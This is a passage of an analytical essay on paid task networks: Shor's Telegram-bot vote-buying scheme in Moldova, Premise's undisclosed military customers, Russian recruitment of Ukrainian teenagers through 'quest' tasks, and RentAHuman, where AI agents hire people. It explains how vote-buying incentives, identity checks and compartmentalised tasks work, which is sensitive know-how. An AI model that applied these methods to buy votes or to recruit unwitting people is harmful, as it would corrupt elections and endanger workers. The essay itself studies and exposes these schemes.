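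The largest reward, 5,000 lei ($280), required a majority at the user's own polling station to vote against joining the EU and for the presidential candidate of Shor's alliance. Users did not yet know the candidate's name. If the rewards could be combined, someone who earned all of them in one month would have received 9,000 lei.

### A bonus for the whole polling station

Because the ballot is secret, people who buy votes cannot check whether a voter took the money and voted for someone else. Shor's bonus avoided this problem because it was paid according to the official count, which anyone can check. It gave users a reason to persuade their neighbours as well as to vote, and they did not have to show whom they had persuaded.

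The bonus was a weak incentive for any one person, though. Suppose 600 other people vote at the station and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. The chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about √(2/(π × 600)), or 3.3%. Voting against therefore adds about 163 lei to the user's expected bonus, roughly what a Facebook post paid. Bringing ten extra opponents to the polls adds about 800 lei. If each of the 600 is instead 55% likely to vote yes, a tie is so unlikely that one vote adds only 8 lei.

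In a village that was already firmly against the EU, every user would get 5,000 lei for a result they had not caused, so Shor would have paid the most where he least needed their help. But he would have owed nothing where the vote went the other way, much as the MIT balloon team would have owed nothing if it had lost. It is unclear whether anybody received the bonus. ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025), the final report of the main international election observers, quotes Shor as promising it for "the region where you work". One person's effort would matter even less in an area larger than a polling station.

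Police said that the network's local coordinators also checked whether individuals had voted as promised, and that voters could photograph their ballot papers in the booth (DW, *Moldovan Police explain how Russia meddled in recent polls*, 2024). ODIHR found that the layout of some polling stations and the position of some cameras weakened ballot secrecy, and its observers saw isolated cases of group voting and of people tracking voters.

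### What registration did for trust and control

To register, users gave their phone number and location, photographed their identity document and scanned their face. They also accepted terms that barred comments contradicting Russian law. They then became "volunteers" of Evrazia, a Russian-linked organisation that the United States had sanctioned earlier that month over an alleged vote-buying scheme. A few days later they got a message about an account in their name at Promsvyazbank, a state-owned Russian bank also under sanctions.

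The offer looked more like a job because users had a contract guide, a bank account and the promise of a team of lawyers, and received messages from the bot assuring them that they were not committing electoral corruption. As in a task scam, the first payment also made it easier to believe that more would follow.

The network learned who its workers were and roughly where they lived. Asking for a face and a document also makes it harder for one person to collect several rewards under invented names, a form of cheating that the balloon contest's rule could not prevent. People who had handed over their documents could hardly deny having joined. The bot's messages told users not to talk to the police without the organisation's lawyer and "categorically not to give the phone" to them, which is hard to reconcile with the assurance that everything was legal.

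The identity check was weak. Măriuța Nistor and Natalia Zaharescu, reporters for the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă, joined the network in 2024 with altered identity cards, and Promsvyazbank opened accounts in both false identities. Nistor received 30,000 roubles in two payments during the investigation, according to an account published by the European Press Prize.

### Bosses, couriers and commissions

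At a protest outside a courthouse in June, a protester told Nistor that people came for the money. He said they got 1,000 lei a month whether or not they turned up, and would soon get 3,000. He introduced her to his "boss", Raisa, who ran a group in the village of Dobrogea and accepted only people with a registered address there, presumably because they would vote there.

Raisa's superior, Alexandru, explained that the network wanted everyone in a chatbot to avoid the cost of sending people to fetch the pay from Moscow. Each trip had cost 1,000 euros per person, before hotels and living expenses. The bot and the bank replaced these couriers, but the network still needed organisers because most of the activists were elderly and registered at a village meeting where Alexandru helped them with their phones.

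The chatbots did not get rid of middlemen either. Nistor's first 15,000 roubles were worth about 2,700 lei. After bank fees and conversion into cash through an intermediary, she was due 2,300. Raisa gave her 1,300 and kept 1,000, saying Nistor had barely done anything. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of selfish middlemen predicts this kind of behaviour, and a fixed rate in an app does not prevent it if the worker still has to collect the cash from a neighbour.

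Raisa also called constantly, and scolded Nistor for not sending photographs to prove she had handed out leaflets. At one meeting, Alexandru complained that people were there only for the money, and Raisa replied that of course they were.

Zaharescu's group in Chișinău, the capital, paid "bonuses" for recruits, and each activist was supposed to register at least ten supporters. An organiser gave her 400 lei for attending one presidential candidate's meeting. A young man who had brought nine people to it collected about 4,000 lei, equivalent to 400 for each of the ten.

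These workers knew much more about the plan than the people who photographed shop fronts in the earlier example. They knew the network was Shor's and that it wanted a no vote in the referendum. But they learned which presidential candidate to support only on the day before the vote, when Zaharescu's group leader named Victoria Furtună, officially an independent. The leader had told Zaharescu that she knew how many supporters her sector had, and that if turnout fell short, "it means people are lying". On election day she demanded to know how many of each activist's supporters had voted by 3:45 p.m.

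### How many people and how much money

The numbers for this network vary by a factor of forty, partly because they measure different things. The police figures come from announcements reported by DFRLab, The Moscow Times, DW and Euromaidan Press' *Russia-based oligarch funneled $39 million into vote-buying scheme in Moldova*. The largest sum comes from a later briefing by Prime Minister Dorin Recean, reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia spends nearly $220 million to rig Moldova's election, EU referendum*.

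| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 800,000 people | Shor, October 2024 | "Patriots" he said the STOP EU bot had gathered |
| About 20,000 people | DFRLab, October 2024 | Users shown in the bot's own data |
| 70,000 people | Police, October 3, 2024 | Sympathisers who would vote as told for money |
| 130,000 people, over $15 million | Police, October 3, 2024 | Recipients of transfers from Russia, September only |
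| 138,000 people, $39 million | Police, late October 2024 | Recipients found since April; transfers in September and October |
| Up to 300,000 votes | President Maia Sandu, October 20, 2024 | Votes that criminal groups had tried to buy |
| Nearly €200 million | Recean, April 2025 | Russian spending to buy votes in the 2024 election and referendum |

Shor's figure of 800,000 can be ignored because it would be about a third of Moldova's population. The figure of 20,000 covers only one of the network's many bots. Even the 138,000 is uncertain. DW describes it as people with accounts at the bank, while Perepechko's *In October the Russian Federation transferred more than $24 million to Moldova* describes it as mobile numbers registered in the system. The number of people involved could be lower or higher, since one person can have two numbers and a whole family can use one account.

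DW also reports an estimate that two to four other people, mostly relatives, were involved for each user. That would bring the total to between 414,000 and 690,000, well above Sandu's 300,000. The 138,000 users alone were equal to more than 10% of those who voted inside Moldova, so the total would be equal to at least 30%, and perhaps half. This is hard to believe unless the total includes many people who never voted.

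ODIHR cites police figures of 130 leaders, nearly 2,000 poll workers, over 50,000 activists and over 80,000 people who received between 800 and 1,500 lei to vote as instructed. If each of those 80,000 voters got 1,500 lei once, the payments came to about $7 million. Most of the $39 million must then have gone to activists and organisers, at an average of around $600 each. A chatbot that could do the organisers' job would therefore have saved Shor far more than one that bargained over the price of a vote.

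### What the platforms removed

On October 10, Telegram blocked fifteen channels and ninety-five chatbots linked to the Victory Bloc, but it missed STOP EU. Users of the blocked bots were encouraged to move there, and its number of users rose from 16,000 to more than 20,000 in the last days before the vote.

Facebook's owner, Meta, had blocked Shor's own pages in June. In October it removed a network of about a dozen fake Russian-language news brands that used money, food and concert tickets to attract followers. Meanwhile, pages with names like "Patriotism and Progress in Moldova" ran advertisements that led to the chatbot. Meta eventually blocked the ten of these pages that DFRLab analysed, and twenty-two others that had run €36,500 worth of advertisements in a month.

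Closing a bot evidently does little to stop its operators if they can still reach its users and redirect them. Blocking the payments might have done more. Moldova's intelligence service got mobile operators to block the bank's app, but the network told people how to get around that too.

### The paid posters of 2025

Four days after the presidential run-off in November 2024, someone from the Victory Bloc's office phoned Zaharescu, addressed her by her false name, and offered her free social media training. Her newspaper had already exposed that name, but nobody had taken it off the list. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army* follows her second stint in the network, which was preparing for the parliamentary elections of September 28, 2025.

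The early tasks were light. At New Year, activists filmed themselves dancing by a Christmas tree with slogans such as "gas for one leu" on the screen, and the ten with the most views won iPhones. The instructors told them not to mention any politician yet. In January the activists received an order to attack the mayor of Chișinău, and some objected. An instructor called Adam replied that this was not "an enthusiasts' club" and that anyone who disliked the work should leave. The mayor did not come up again while Zaharescu was there. Apparently, unpaid volunteers who can read what they are posting can still refuse to post it, even after agreeing to earlier tasks.

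In February 2025 the organisers chose the most diligent trainees for a paid project, InfoLeader. A chatbot recorded their details and counted the posts they submitted. Adam said the pay would come from Moscow through Promsvyazbank. After a month, the organisers asked Zaharescu for her identity data and account number, and she gave those of the exposed character. Within days they removed her from the group and deleted their conversations with her, so she was never paid.

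In the operation that DFRLab's *Paid to post* describes, Telegram bots assigned tasks, monitored whether people were keeping up, and collected links to the finished posts, which determined the pay. Russian-speaking "curators" decided what to say, ran the training and held audio calls at eight every evening. By August they had recruited about 200 InfoLeaders, not all of them active.

DFRLab collected data on 253 accounts, which had produced 28,708 posts and about 55.4 million views. (Its figures for TikTok, Facebook and Instagram add up to 248 accounts, so five are unexplained.) There were more accounts than recruits, which fits Adam's request that activists each have three expendable accounts. The average post got about 1,900 views. That is respectable in a country of 2.4 million people, but one person can account for many views, and the curators had told participants to like, share and comment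 on each other's posts.

The clearest pay figures come from the BBC's *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe*, in which a coordinator offered an undercover reporter called Ana 3,000 lei ($170) a month to post on TikTok and Facebook. If all 200 recruits were paid that rate, they would have cost $34,000 a month. The network published 12,655 posts between July and September, so each post would have cost about $8, the same as the advertised price of a Facebook post in 2024. This comparison is rough because some recruits were idle and others may have earned more or less.

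Ana's instructions included unfounded claims that the government planned to falsify the results and that President Sandu was involved in child trafficking. Earlier tasks in the same group had been patriotic posts about figures from Moldovan history.

The coordinator also offered 200 lei ($12) an hour, in cash, to interview people in the capital for an opinion poll by an organisation that did not exist. Interviewers learned how to subtly sway the answers, and had to secretly record anyone who supported the pro-Russian opposition. The coordinator said this was to "prevent the vote from being rigged". The BBC concluded that the recordings and results could be used as supposed proof of fraud if the governing party won. An interview about voting intentions is an ordinary micro-task, and the people who answered the questions could not have known what their answers were for.

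### Paying for crowds

In August 2025 Shor offered $3,000 a month to people who would protest against the government in Chișinău. *Interfering from Exile*, by Nazari, Kubś and colleagues, describes the Telegram bot that went with the offer. Journalists who registered with invented details had to supply passport data, a phone number, a location and an image of a face. The day before the protest, participants received a message telling them to share their live location while they were there. A live location is much better proof of attendance than a photograph, and it would also have shown the organisers where participants were in the crowd. Shor said the money was compensation for lost wages, not payment for demonstrating.

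The channels and groups that spread this offer had 366,000 followers or members in total, but Nazari and colleagues could confirm only that it reached about 30,500 people. One network that promoted the bot on the Russian social media site Odnoklassniki published 5,133 posts in all, and 78% of them came from thirteen accounts. Fewer than half of the posts openly supported Shor. TikTok removed all but two of the accounts the researchers reported, while Meta removed the video but not the accounts.

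A separate platform, TAITO, made arrangements with activists more formal. According to Moldova Live's *Shor’s New Vote-Buying Scheme*, 242 "top activists" passed its training and tests, signed digital contracts and received 15,000 lei a month, each to look after ten supporters. The app also required them to confirm that they would obey the Victory Bloc's leaders. UNN's *Pro-Russian scheme to bribe voters through an app exposed in Moldova* describes people who answered advertisements for putting up posters or attending rallies and never received the promised money. The two accounts may concern different groups. A network that paid its organisers but cheated its casual workers would save money for a while, but would soon have no one left to do the casual work.

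### What language models did

People in the network used language models to write posts. The BBC's reporter and the other recruits learned to produce posts with ChatGPT, and were warned that too much AI would make the posts look less "organic". A curator recommended that Zaharescu's group use ChatGPT to reword the set texts, so that hundreds of people would not publish identical ones. Other fake accounts sometimes used AI-generated videos during the campaign, according to ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova Parliamentary Elections 28 September 2025* (2026).

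The chatbots were probably much simpler. Users chose a language, uploaded documents, read fixed messages and submitted links, and ordinary software can handle all of that. None of the undercover reporters describes a bot that argued with them, answered an unexpected question or made up a task. Curators did those things by voice and in private messages.

Automating the rewording was still useful. The curators wanted what Adam called a "bot farm" that would look like separate people with their own opinions. They got it by paying real people to supply the accounts and faces while ChatGPT varied the sentences. A network could instead use automated personas that imitate citizens, but these cannot attend a protest or vote.

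### What can be inferred about votes

The referendum passed with 50.39% in favour, according to the count NPR (2024) reported the next day. It would have failed if four in every thousand voters had switched from yes to no. Early results had pointed to a no, but votes from Moldovans abroad decided the outcome. Sandu won 42.5% in the first round of the presidential election and won re-election in the run-off on November 3 (Parmentier, 2025).

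Shor therefore lost both votes, but the payments may have brought him close in the referendum. If more than 10% of voters inside the country took money, the payments could have shifted the result by many times the margin. The actual effect depends on what these people would have done without the money. An EU supporter who switches sides for money changes the gap by two votes, an opponent who would otherwise have stayed at home changes it by one, and an opponent who would have voted anyway doesn't change it.

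Suppose one in ten voters inside Moldova took the money. If a fifth of them would otherwise have voted yes, the payments raised the no share there by two percentage points. If all of them were committed opponents who would have voted anyway, the payments had no effect on it. The undercover reports suggest that many were such opponents. Nistor met her contact at a protest for Shor's allies, and Raisa assumed that she would not vote for Sandu.

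Opinion polls had predicted a clear yes, so bought votes could explain some of the shortfall. But polls can also miss by several points for other reasons. For example, people may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they oppose a popular cause. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the payments. Researchers might be able to do so with the police's list of 138,000 phone numbers, by comparing how the vote changed in places with many recipients and in places with few. They would have to account for the network having recruited where Shor was already popular.

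The run-off is weak evidence that the payments could be countered. Police searched premises, fined people and sent text messages urging voters not to sell their votes, and PISM's *Russian Interference Nearly Overwhelmed Moldovan Presidential Election-Referendum Vote* reports a new €1,900 fine for taking the money. The network told its members to vote for Sandu's opponent, but Sandu won. *2024 Moldavian Elections* (Culeac, 2024) attributes her win to strong turnout by pro-European voters as well as to the police, and the two effects can't be separated.

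In 2025 the governing Party of Action and Solidarity won 50.16% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, with 99.91% of ballots counted, according to Hungarian Conservative's *EU Wins over Russia in Moldova’s ‘Dirty’ Election*. The pro-Russian Patriotic Bloc came second with 24.19%. ODIHR again found credible evidence of extensive vote-buying schemes, but reported that active policing was seen as a deterrent.

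The 55 million views did not prevent this result, but the governing party might have won by more without them. The posts also had no single purpose that a vote count could measure. Some showed people dancing by a Christmas tree. Only 299 mentioned Moldova Mare, the party that at least some of the network switched to supporting, while 7,660 mentioned the governing party.

### Trials and new rules

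Small participants faced consequences first, and by late October 2024 the police had fined about 500 people for taking money. EDMO's *Moldova between the elections* (2024) reports that the National Anti-Corruption Center had imposed over 2 million lei in fines and that Raisa, by then known nationally as "Tanti Raia", was under house arrest. Sereteanu's *«Тетя Рая» и еще двое фигурантов дела об электоральной коррупции* (2026) reports that a court gave her and two others suspended sentences in July 2026, and that prosecutors said they would appeal.

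Courts have punished people higher up in the network more harshly, mostly for the illegal party funding that sustained it. In June 2026, Marina Tauber, a leading figure in the Victory Bloc, lost her appeal against a sentence of seven and a half years, according to Європейська правда's *У Молдові залишили незмінним вирок для соратниці Шора, засудженої до 7,5 років* (2026). On December 4, PRO TV Chișinău's *Fostul lider al fostului Partid Politic „Șor” din Telenești* (2026) reported a four-year prison sentence for a former local leader of Shor's old party. Prosecutors said she had helped it accept more than 2.5 million lei in 2022, some of which was used to pay people to protest.

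Calmis found in *Șor și cei 40 de complici* that at least 17 of 40 accomplices tried in Moldova had left the country before their conviction. In November 2026, prosecutors announced that Shor would face another trial in his absence. They accuse him of secretly giving $452,700 to a pro-European party so that it would serve his group's interests, according to Tribuna's *Ilan Șor* (2026). If this is true, the party's ordinary supporters were campaigning without pay for a man they would have opposed.

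Parliament also changed the law before the 2025 elections to define electoral corruption more clearly and toughen penalties. But courts could now suspend a party during a campaign without warning it first, and in the last two days before the vote the authorities excluded two parties over alleged illicit funding. One of them got its appeal decision only a few hours before the polls closed, which ODIHR judged inconsistent with international standards.

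## People who did not know whom they worked for: Premise and the "quest" cases in Ukraine

People who campaigned for Shor's network generally knew which side they were helping. Premise, a San Francisco company with a micro-task phone app, did not tell its workers which customer would receive their photographs. It launched in 2013 to collect information such as food prices for development agencies and charities, and later sold the same service to businesses and the US military.

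### Premise and its military customers

The Wall Street Journal reported on this military work in June 2021. By 2019 Premise had 600,000 workers in 43 countries, according to PetaPixel's *Photo App Turns Users Into Unwitting Spies for US Military* (2021), which summarises the Journal's findings. A task that took a few minutes, such as photographing a shop or counting cash machines, might pay 5 to 10 cents. Premise had earned at least $5 million from military projects since 2017. About half of its clients were private businesses, so many of the photographs were unrelated to military work.

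In a 2019 proposal to a US special operations task force in Afghanistan, Premise said it could design tasks to "safeguard true intent", Gizmodo reported, so workers would not necessarily know they were helping a government operation. Premise told the Journal that the document described possibilities, not its actual work for military clients. Another document mentioned "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops, which would give workers a reason to move around while their phones gathered data in the background. The customer might have no interest in the bus stops, so even a worker who thought hard about the task could miss its purpose.

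One user in Kabul became suspicious after the app posted several requests for photographs of Shia mosques in an area that militants had repeatedly attacked. He thought the tasks could involve spying and turned them down. Premise said it assigned photographs of religious buildings all over the world.

### Whether the workers were "unwitting"

Premise (2021) objected to the Journal's use of this word. The company said it told workers from the start that it would pay them for data, own the data and sell it to others, including governments. It also pointed out that market research firms rarely name the customer.

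This defence is fair for a survey about coffee prices but weaker for workers in a war zone, who may care a great deal whether the customer is a coffee company or a foreign army. Premise's chief executive, Maury Blackman, effectively conceded this in August 2023, when he asked a court to keep the company's clients secret. His declaration, which the journalist Jack Poulson published, confirmed that some were in "the military and intelligence sectors" and warned that naming them could put workers at risk "simply by virtue of having the Premise app on their phones". Poulson is not a neutral source, because Blackman sued him for $25 million, but these words come from a court filing. Secrecy may protect workers while it lasts, but they can't weigh a risk they don't know about, and the 2021 article had already exposed them to it.

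Tasks with a harmless purpose could still put workers in danger. In 2019 Premise asked people in Ukraine to photograph certain fields, and one was next to a military checkpoint. Armed soldiers chased the worker away, according to a Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*. The photographs were for Descartes Labs, a contractor that was testing whether its software could distinguish barley from wheat in satellite images. DARPA, the agency behind the balloon contest, funded the work. Every participant in that contest had known DARPA's name. Premise said it deleted the task as soon as it learned of the checkpoint.

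In February 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion began, the General Staff of Ukraine's armed forces accused Premise of collecting information for Russia. Screenshots of Premise's tasks spread on social media, and Butler's *Micro-War*, an academic commentary from those first days, treated them as apparent confirmation. Premise denied the accusation and suspended its work in Ukraine. It resumed on March 2, saying that Google and an unnamed law enforcement body had found no basis for the claim (Premise (2022)).

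The screenshots could not have shown whom the tasks were for, because a request to report on roads and hospitals could come from an aid agency planning deliveries or from an army planning an attack. In its explanation, Premise compared its most common location tasks in Ukraine with those in Nigeria and found them virtually the same.

In *Prioritizing Contributor Safety Around The World*, Premise later told its workers that there were 6 million of them in 140 countries. In August 2025 it sold its public sector business to Culmen International, a US security and logistics contractor. MergerLinks (2025) quotes Culmen's founder as valuing Premise's local data from regions "facing conflict, fragility, or limited infrastructure". Poulson found in *Foreign weapons acquirer purchases gig-work polling firm* that Culmen was soon advertising for an engineer to work on the "Premise Data Platform", so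 the platform evidently continued after the sale.

### The "quest game" in Kharkiv

In December 2024 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU or SSU) announced that it had detained two groups of 15- and 16-year-olds in Kharkiv, a city near the Russian border. Its statement, *SSU and National Police detain minors in Kharkiv who spied for FSB*, says they worked for Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) under the guise of a "quest game".

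According to the statement, the game required players to go to a given location, take photographs and videos, and write a short description of the area. Each group sent its results to an FSB handler in anonymous chats, and Russia used them for air strikes on the city. The SBU also accuses the groups of arson. It caught them photographing military sites and says the organiser of one group could receive a life sentence. It identified the go-between as a Russian police officer.

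The SBU said two of the teenagers believed they were playing a game with a cash reward for the winners, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in June 2025. That belief would explain why they took photographs for a stranger, but it explains arson much less well. Perhaps some of them understood more than others, or came to understand more over time. In its statement, the SBU described each group as a whole and did not say what any particular child believed.

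The SBU is part of a government at war with Russia, and its account is not a court's finding. The two countries accuse each other of the same thing. A representative of Ukraine's military intelligence has said that Ukraine runs similar operations in Russia, according to LB.ua's *Russia recruits elderly people for sabotage in Ukraine*. The FSB reported 56 arrests of recruits aged 12 to 24 in one year (Radio Svoboda, October 2026). Each government has reason to portray the other as corrupting children, though this doesn't make either account false.

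### How many people were recruited

The SBU told the Financial Times that it had arrested more than 700 people since spring 2024 for spying, arson and bomb plots that Russian agents directed remotely. About 175 of them were under 18. Later figures come from InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026), which reports official replies to Radio Liberty, and from ZMINA's *Forty-four cases of child recruitment by Russian special services* (2026).

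| Who counted | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | Spring 2024 to June 2025 | Over 700 arrests, about 175 of them minors |
| SBU | 2024 to November 2026 | 365 minors recruited, 26.4% of all recruits |
| Prosecutor General | February 2022 to November 2026 | 45 minors charged, 23 of them convicted |
| Kharkiv regional prosecutor | February 2022 to July 2026 | 44 cases of recruited children, 21 convicted |
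| United Nations | 2025 | 24 children verified |

If the 365 minors are 26.4% of the total, the SBU had counted about 1,380 recruits of all ages by November 2026. This is nearly double the 2025 figure, but the pace had not increased. The earlier total averages about 50 people a month, including 12 or 13 minors, and the additional recruits average about 40 a month, including 11 minors. The comparison is rough because the SBU counted arrests in the first total and people recruited in the second.

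Prosecutors have charged only about one in eight of the 365 minors. Some of the others may have been under 14, the minimum age of criminal responsibility for such offences, or may have gone to the police themselves. The figures probably also use different definitions, because otherwise the Kharkiv region alone would account for 21 of the country's 23 convictions. The United Nations total is the only one from outside Ukraine's government. It includes only cases that UN staff could verify, so it is best read as a minimum. The UN attributes four of its 24 cases to Russian armed forces and the other 20 to unidentified perpetrators.

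The number of serious attacks is also uncertain. According to Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026), police counted nine terrorist attacks by recruits in 2024 and 61 in 2025, including 27 foiled plots. Ukrinform's *Police receive over 130 reports of Russian intel attempting to recruit minors* instead counts the 27 in addition to the 61. There were 31 more attacks by mid-August 2026, a rate of about 50 a year. That rate is higher than in 2025 if the 61 includes the foiled plots, which would leave 34 attacks carried out, but lower if it doesn't.

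### What a task description leaves out

Compartmentalisation worked in these cases because a worker can understand a task and still learn almost nothing about its purpose. To recognise the purpose, the worker would need to know who is paying, what they will do with the result and what they have asked other people to do. Under Premise's *Terms of Use* (2024), a task notice gives the activity, time, place, form of the result and pay. Users also agree that clients, and those clients' own clients, may use what they submit. Premise says it knows which customer requested each task, but it may not know who ends up with the pictures.

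What other workers were asked to do can be the most informative fact a worker is missing. Suppose that one photo task in 1,000 comes from a military customer, and that military customers ask for a certain kind of building 100 times as often as other customers do. A worker who gets one such request should put the chance that the customer is military at about 9%, since the odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999. If the same customer has independently chosen a second building of this kind, the odds rise to 10,000:999, or about 91%. A worker who saw both requests would therefore have good reason to stop, but if the requests go to two different workers, each can reasonably carry on. The man in Kabul, for example, had seen several requests for mosques.

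Talking to other workers does not always help, though. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed a man it calls Ismail for its report on the data firm Appen. He had left Somalia as a child and transcribed Somali recordings for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya. He and his friends asked each other what the recordings were for and could not work it out. One two-minute clip might be of somebody in a market and the next of somebody worried about security in the city. The app did not show the project manager's real name.

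The Bureau reports in the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) that Appen held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, some of them for Somali speech data. The Bureau found no proof that Ismail's transcripts were among the data sold. His managers might not have known who received the transcripts either. One manager who led Somali teams recalled a project that made him feel "part of a war somewhere" and said he could not get further answers.

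Micro-task companies often withhold their customers' identities from workers by default. Workers at Figure Eight, another micro-task firm, labelled data for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. An account executive told The Intercept (2019) that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and that most customers stay anonymous. A customer with something to hide therefore doesn't stand out on such a platform.

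### The unwitting, the wilfully blind and the knowing

Unwitting participants, like the people who photographed fields near Odesa, have no particular reason to suspect a hidden purpose. Wilfully blind participants suspect something but avoid finding out. Knowing participants understand what the work is for, or at least that it is a serious crime.

The SBU said that most of the 700 people arrested had acted knowingly and that some had been duped. Vasyl Bohdan, who heads the police department for juvenile crime prevention, said that the children "for the most part" don't understand what is happening or how serious it is (The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia recruits Ukrainian teens for sabotage, Ukraine races to reach them*). Both could be right, because three quarters of those arrested were adults. The SBU and Bohdan may also mean different things by knowing. A boy who burns a car for money knows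 he is burning a car, but he may not know that a foreign intelligence service is paying him or that he could go to prison for life.

Participants can also be wrong about the danger to themselves. In March 2025 two boys aged 15 and 17 were taking a bomb to a railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk when it exploded, killing one and injuring the other. The SBU believes that their handlers set it off, which the boys had not agreed to even if they knew about the bomb.

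Some recruits could have guessed from the pay that something was wrong. The Financial Times reports promises of $100 to $1,000, and even $100 is a thousand times the 10 cents Premise might pay for a quick photograph. An adult who accepts that much from an anonymous account without asking why looks wilfully blind, but a teenager who has never had a job may not know what a photograph is worth. About 80% of recruited minors acted for money, according to an analysis by a Ukrainian charity and the Prosecutor General's office that InternetUA cites.

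Some recruits did ask what the tasks were for and got a false answer. In June 2025 the SBU warned that Russian agents were posing as Ukrainian officials to deceive or pressure children. By February 2026 they were also phoning older people and describing the tasks as work "in the interests of the state", an SBU adviser said in the LB.ua report. One recruit, a retired serviceman, believed he was working for Ukraine. Euromaidan Press describes callers who accuse people of crimes and offer to help them avoid prosecution if they cooperate.

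A false purpose can be more effective than none, because someone who thinks the security service is calling expects secrecy, while someone who knows nothing about the requester may wonder why the job is secret. The serviceman may have understood the tasks well, but he was wrong about whom he was helping. He also thought he was protecting his country, which gave him a motive that money can't buy.

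People who know the truth may still not be free to stop. Police say handlers often begin with small tasks and later threaten to expose recruits who hesitate. The threat can work as long as recruits are afraid to admit to the first task. Unlike the foot-in-the-door effect, which also starts with a small request, blackmail doesn't require any change in how recruits see themselves.

### How the schemes came to light

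The Journal, not Premise's workers, uncovered the company's military business, using federal spending records, company documents and interviews with former employees. Premise had already sued one former employee, Alex Pompe, in 2019, alleging that he had told the Gates Foundation, a major customer, about its military work. *Gig-work surveillance firm settles case against alleged whistleblower* (Poulson, 2024) reports that Premise settled with him in 2024. Premise's staff wrote and vetted every task, so there were always people inside the company who could object. If an AI agent wrote the tasks itself, no staff would be in that position.

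Ukraine's security service found some recruits by following them. It had been tracking a 16-year-old in Dnipro before officers arrested him as he raised his phone near a military site. Other cases became known because the people approached reported them. The official totals all omit recruits whom nobody noticed or reported.

The government has used text messages, billboards, videos on trains and talks in schools to encourage people to report recruitment attempts. The SBU launched a chatbot for this in December 2024 (The Record's *Ukraine uncovers Russian spy network recruiting teens for espionage*). It had received over 5,000 reports at some point in 2025 (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*) and about 18,000 by February 2026. The number of children who had told the police about an approach rose from about 50 in May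 2025 to 260 in August 2026, and to 285 by December 1, according to InternetUA.

Warnings give people some of the information that a task description leaves out. In the earlier example, a worker who starts out believing that one such offer in 1,000 comes from an enemy puts the chance at only 9% after one suspicious request. If a warning raises the starting estimate to one in 20, the same request raises the chance to 84%. Warnings also lead to more false alarms, such as the one that apparently shut down Premise in Ukraine for several days.

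It is harder to say how many crimes the warnings prevented. The police say that children's reports helped stop attacks that minors were supposed to take part in. Bohdan said in 2025 that successful recruitment of children had fallen "exponentially" over the previous year, but the SBU's totals suggest only a slight decline since then. The figures for the Kharkiv region are more encouraging, with 19 cases in 2024, 19 in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. More reports could mean that children have become more careful, that recruiters are approaching more of them, or both.

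The SBU adviser also said that the service prevents 80% of sabotage and terrorist attacks. Police figures for 2025 imply that the authorities stopped between 31% and 44% of terrorist attacks. The 80% figure may include less serious sabotage, but no agency can know about every plot it missed.

Fear of punishment discourages reporting. Dolecek (2025), in *Russia's exploitation of children in the war in Ukraine*, describes a 19-year-old, Oleh, who accepted a job spray-painting a police station. Against his instructions, he looked inside the bag he had collected and found a bomb. He went straight to the nearest police station, where SBU officers arrested him. Bohdan tells children that it is never too late to come forward and that doing so counts in their favour, but a recruit who has heard about Oleh may not believe him.

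## RentAHuman: a marketplace where AI agents can hire people

RentAHuman, unlike Premise's app, lets software post tasks directly, so an AI agent can offer someone a job that no other person has read. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched the site in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). By December it had more than 787,000 profiles, according to its home page, *Hire humans for any task*.

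### From posting to payment

People who want work create a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. A requester can search the profiles and book someone directly, or post a bounty that states the task, the pay per worker and the number of workers needed. Workers apply for a bounty and the requester chooses among them. Workers submit proof when they finish, and the requester reviews it and releases the payment from escrow. The tasks include walking dogs, describing the taste of food and having a panic attack, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026).

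An AI agent can connect to the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models access to outside tools. The model can then hire a person by calling a tool, as it does to search the web or send an email. The site also has a conventional programming interface (API), which any program can use with a key, and ordinary web pages for people.

The agent may also judge the result. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that workers get paid only once the agent is fully satisfied with their proof that the task was done. As on Mechanical Turk, the requester alone decides whether the work was good enough, but here the worker may not know whether the requester is a person.

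Escrow did not prevent a dispute in March 2026, when a bot called Klawfman hired Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez to return a lobster to the sea and film it. The bot announced that it had released $270 from escrow, but Alvarez complained that he had worked for two days and received nothing. In Futurism's *Liberation Day*, the people who ran the bot said that they had sent the money and that the site might be at fault. Alvarez could not sue the bot. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026), an AI agent has no legal identity, so the other party to the contract has to be its developer, the account owner or the platform.

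Escrow doesn't protect people who do the work before the requester accepts their application. One of the researchers behind Mehta and Deshkumar's February 2026 study of the site applied for a bounty that paid people to follow an Instagram page, then followed the page and sent a screenshot. The requester got the follow but never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is widespread, because 35 of the 37 bounties marked as completed listed no one as hired. This is weak evidence, because a requester might also close a listing after giving up on it or hiring someone elsewhere.

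### Many profiles and few jobs

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch, more than Mechanical Turk's half a million. So about two thirds of its December profiles probably date from those two weeks, when the site was in the news. Signing up once out of curiosity is weak evidence that someone would still take a job ten months later.

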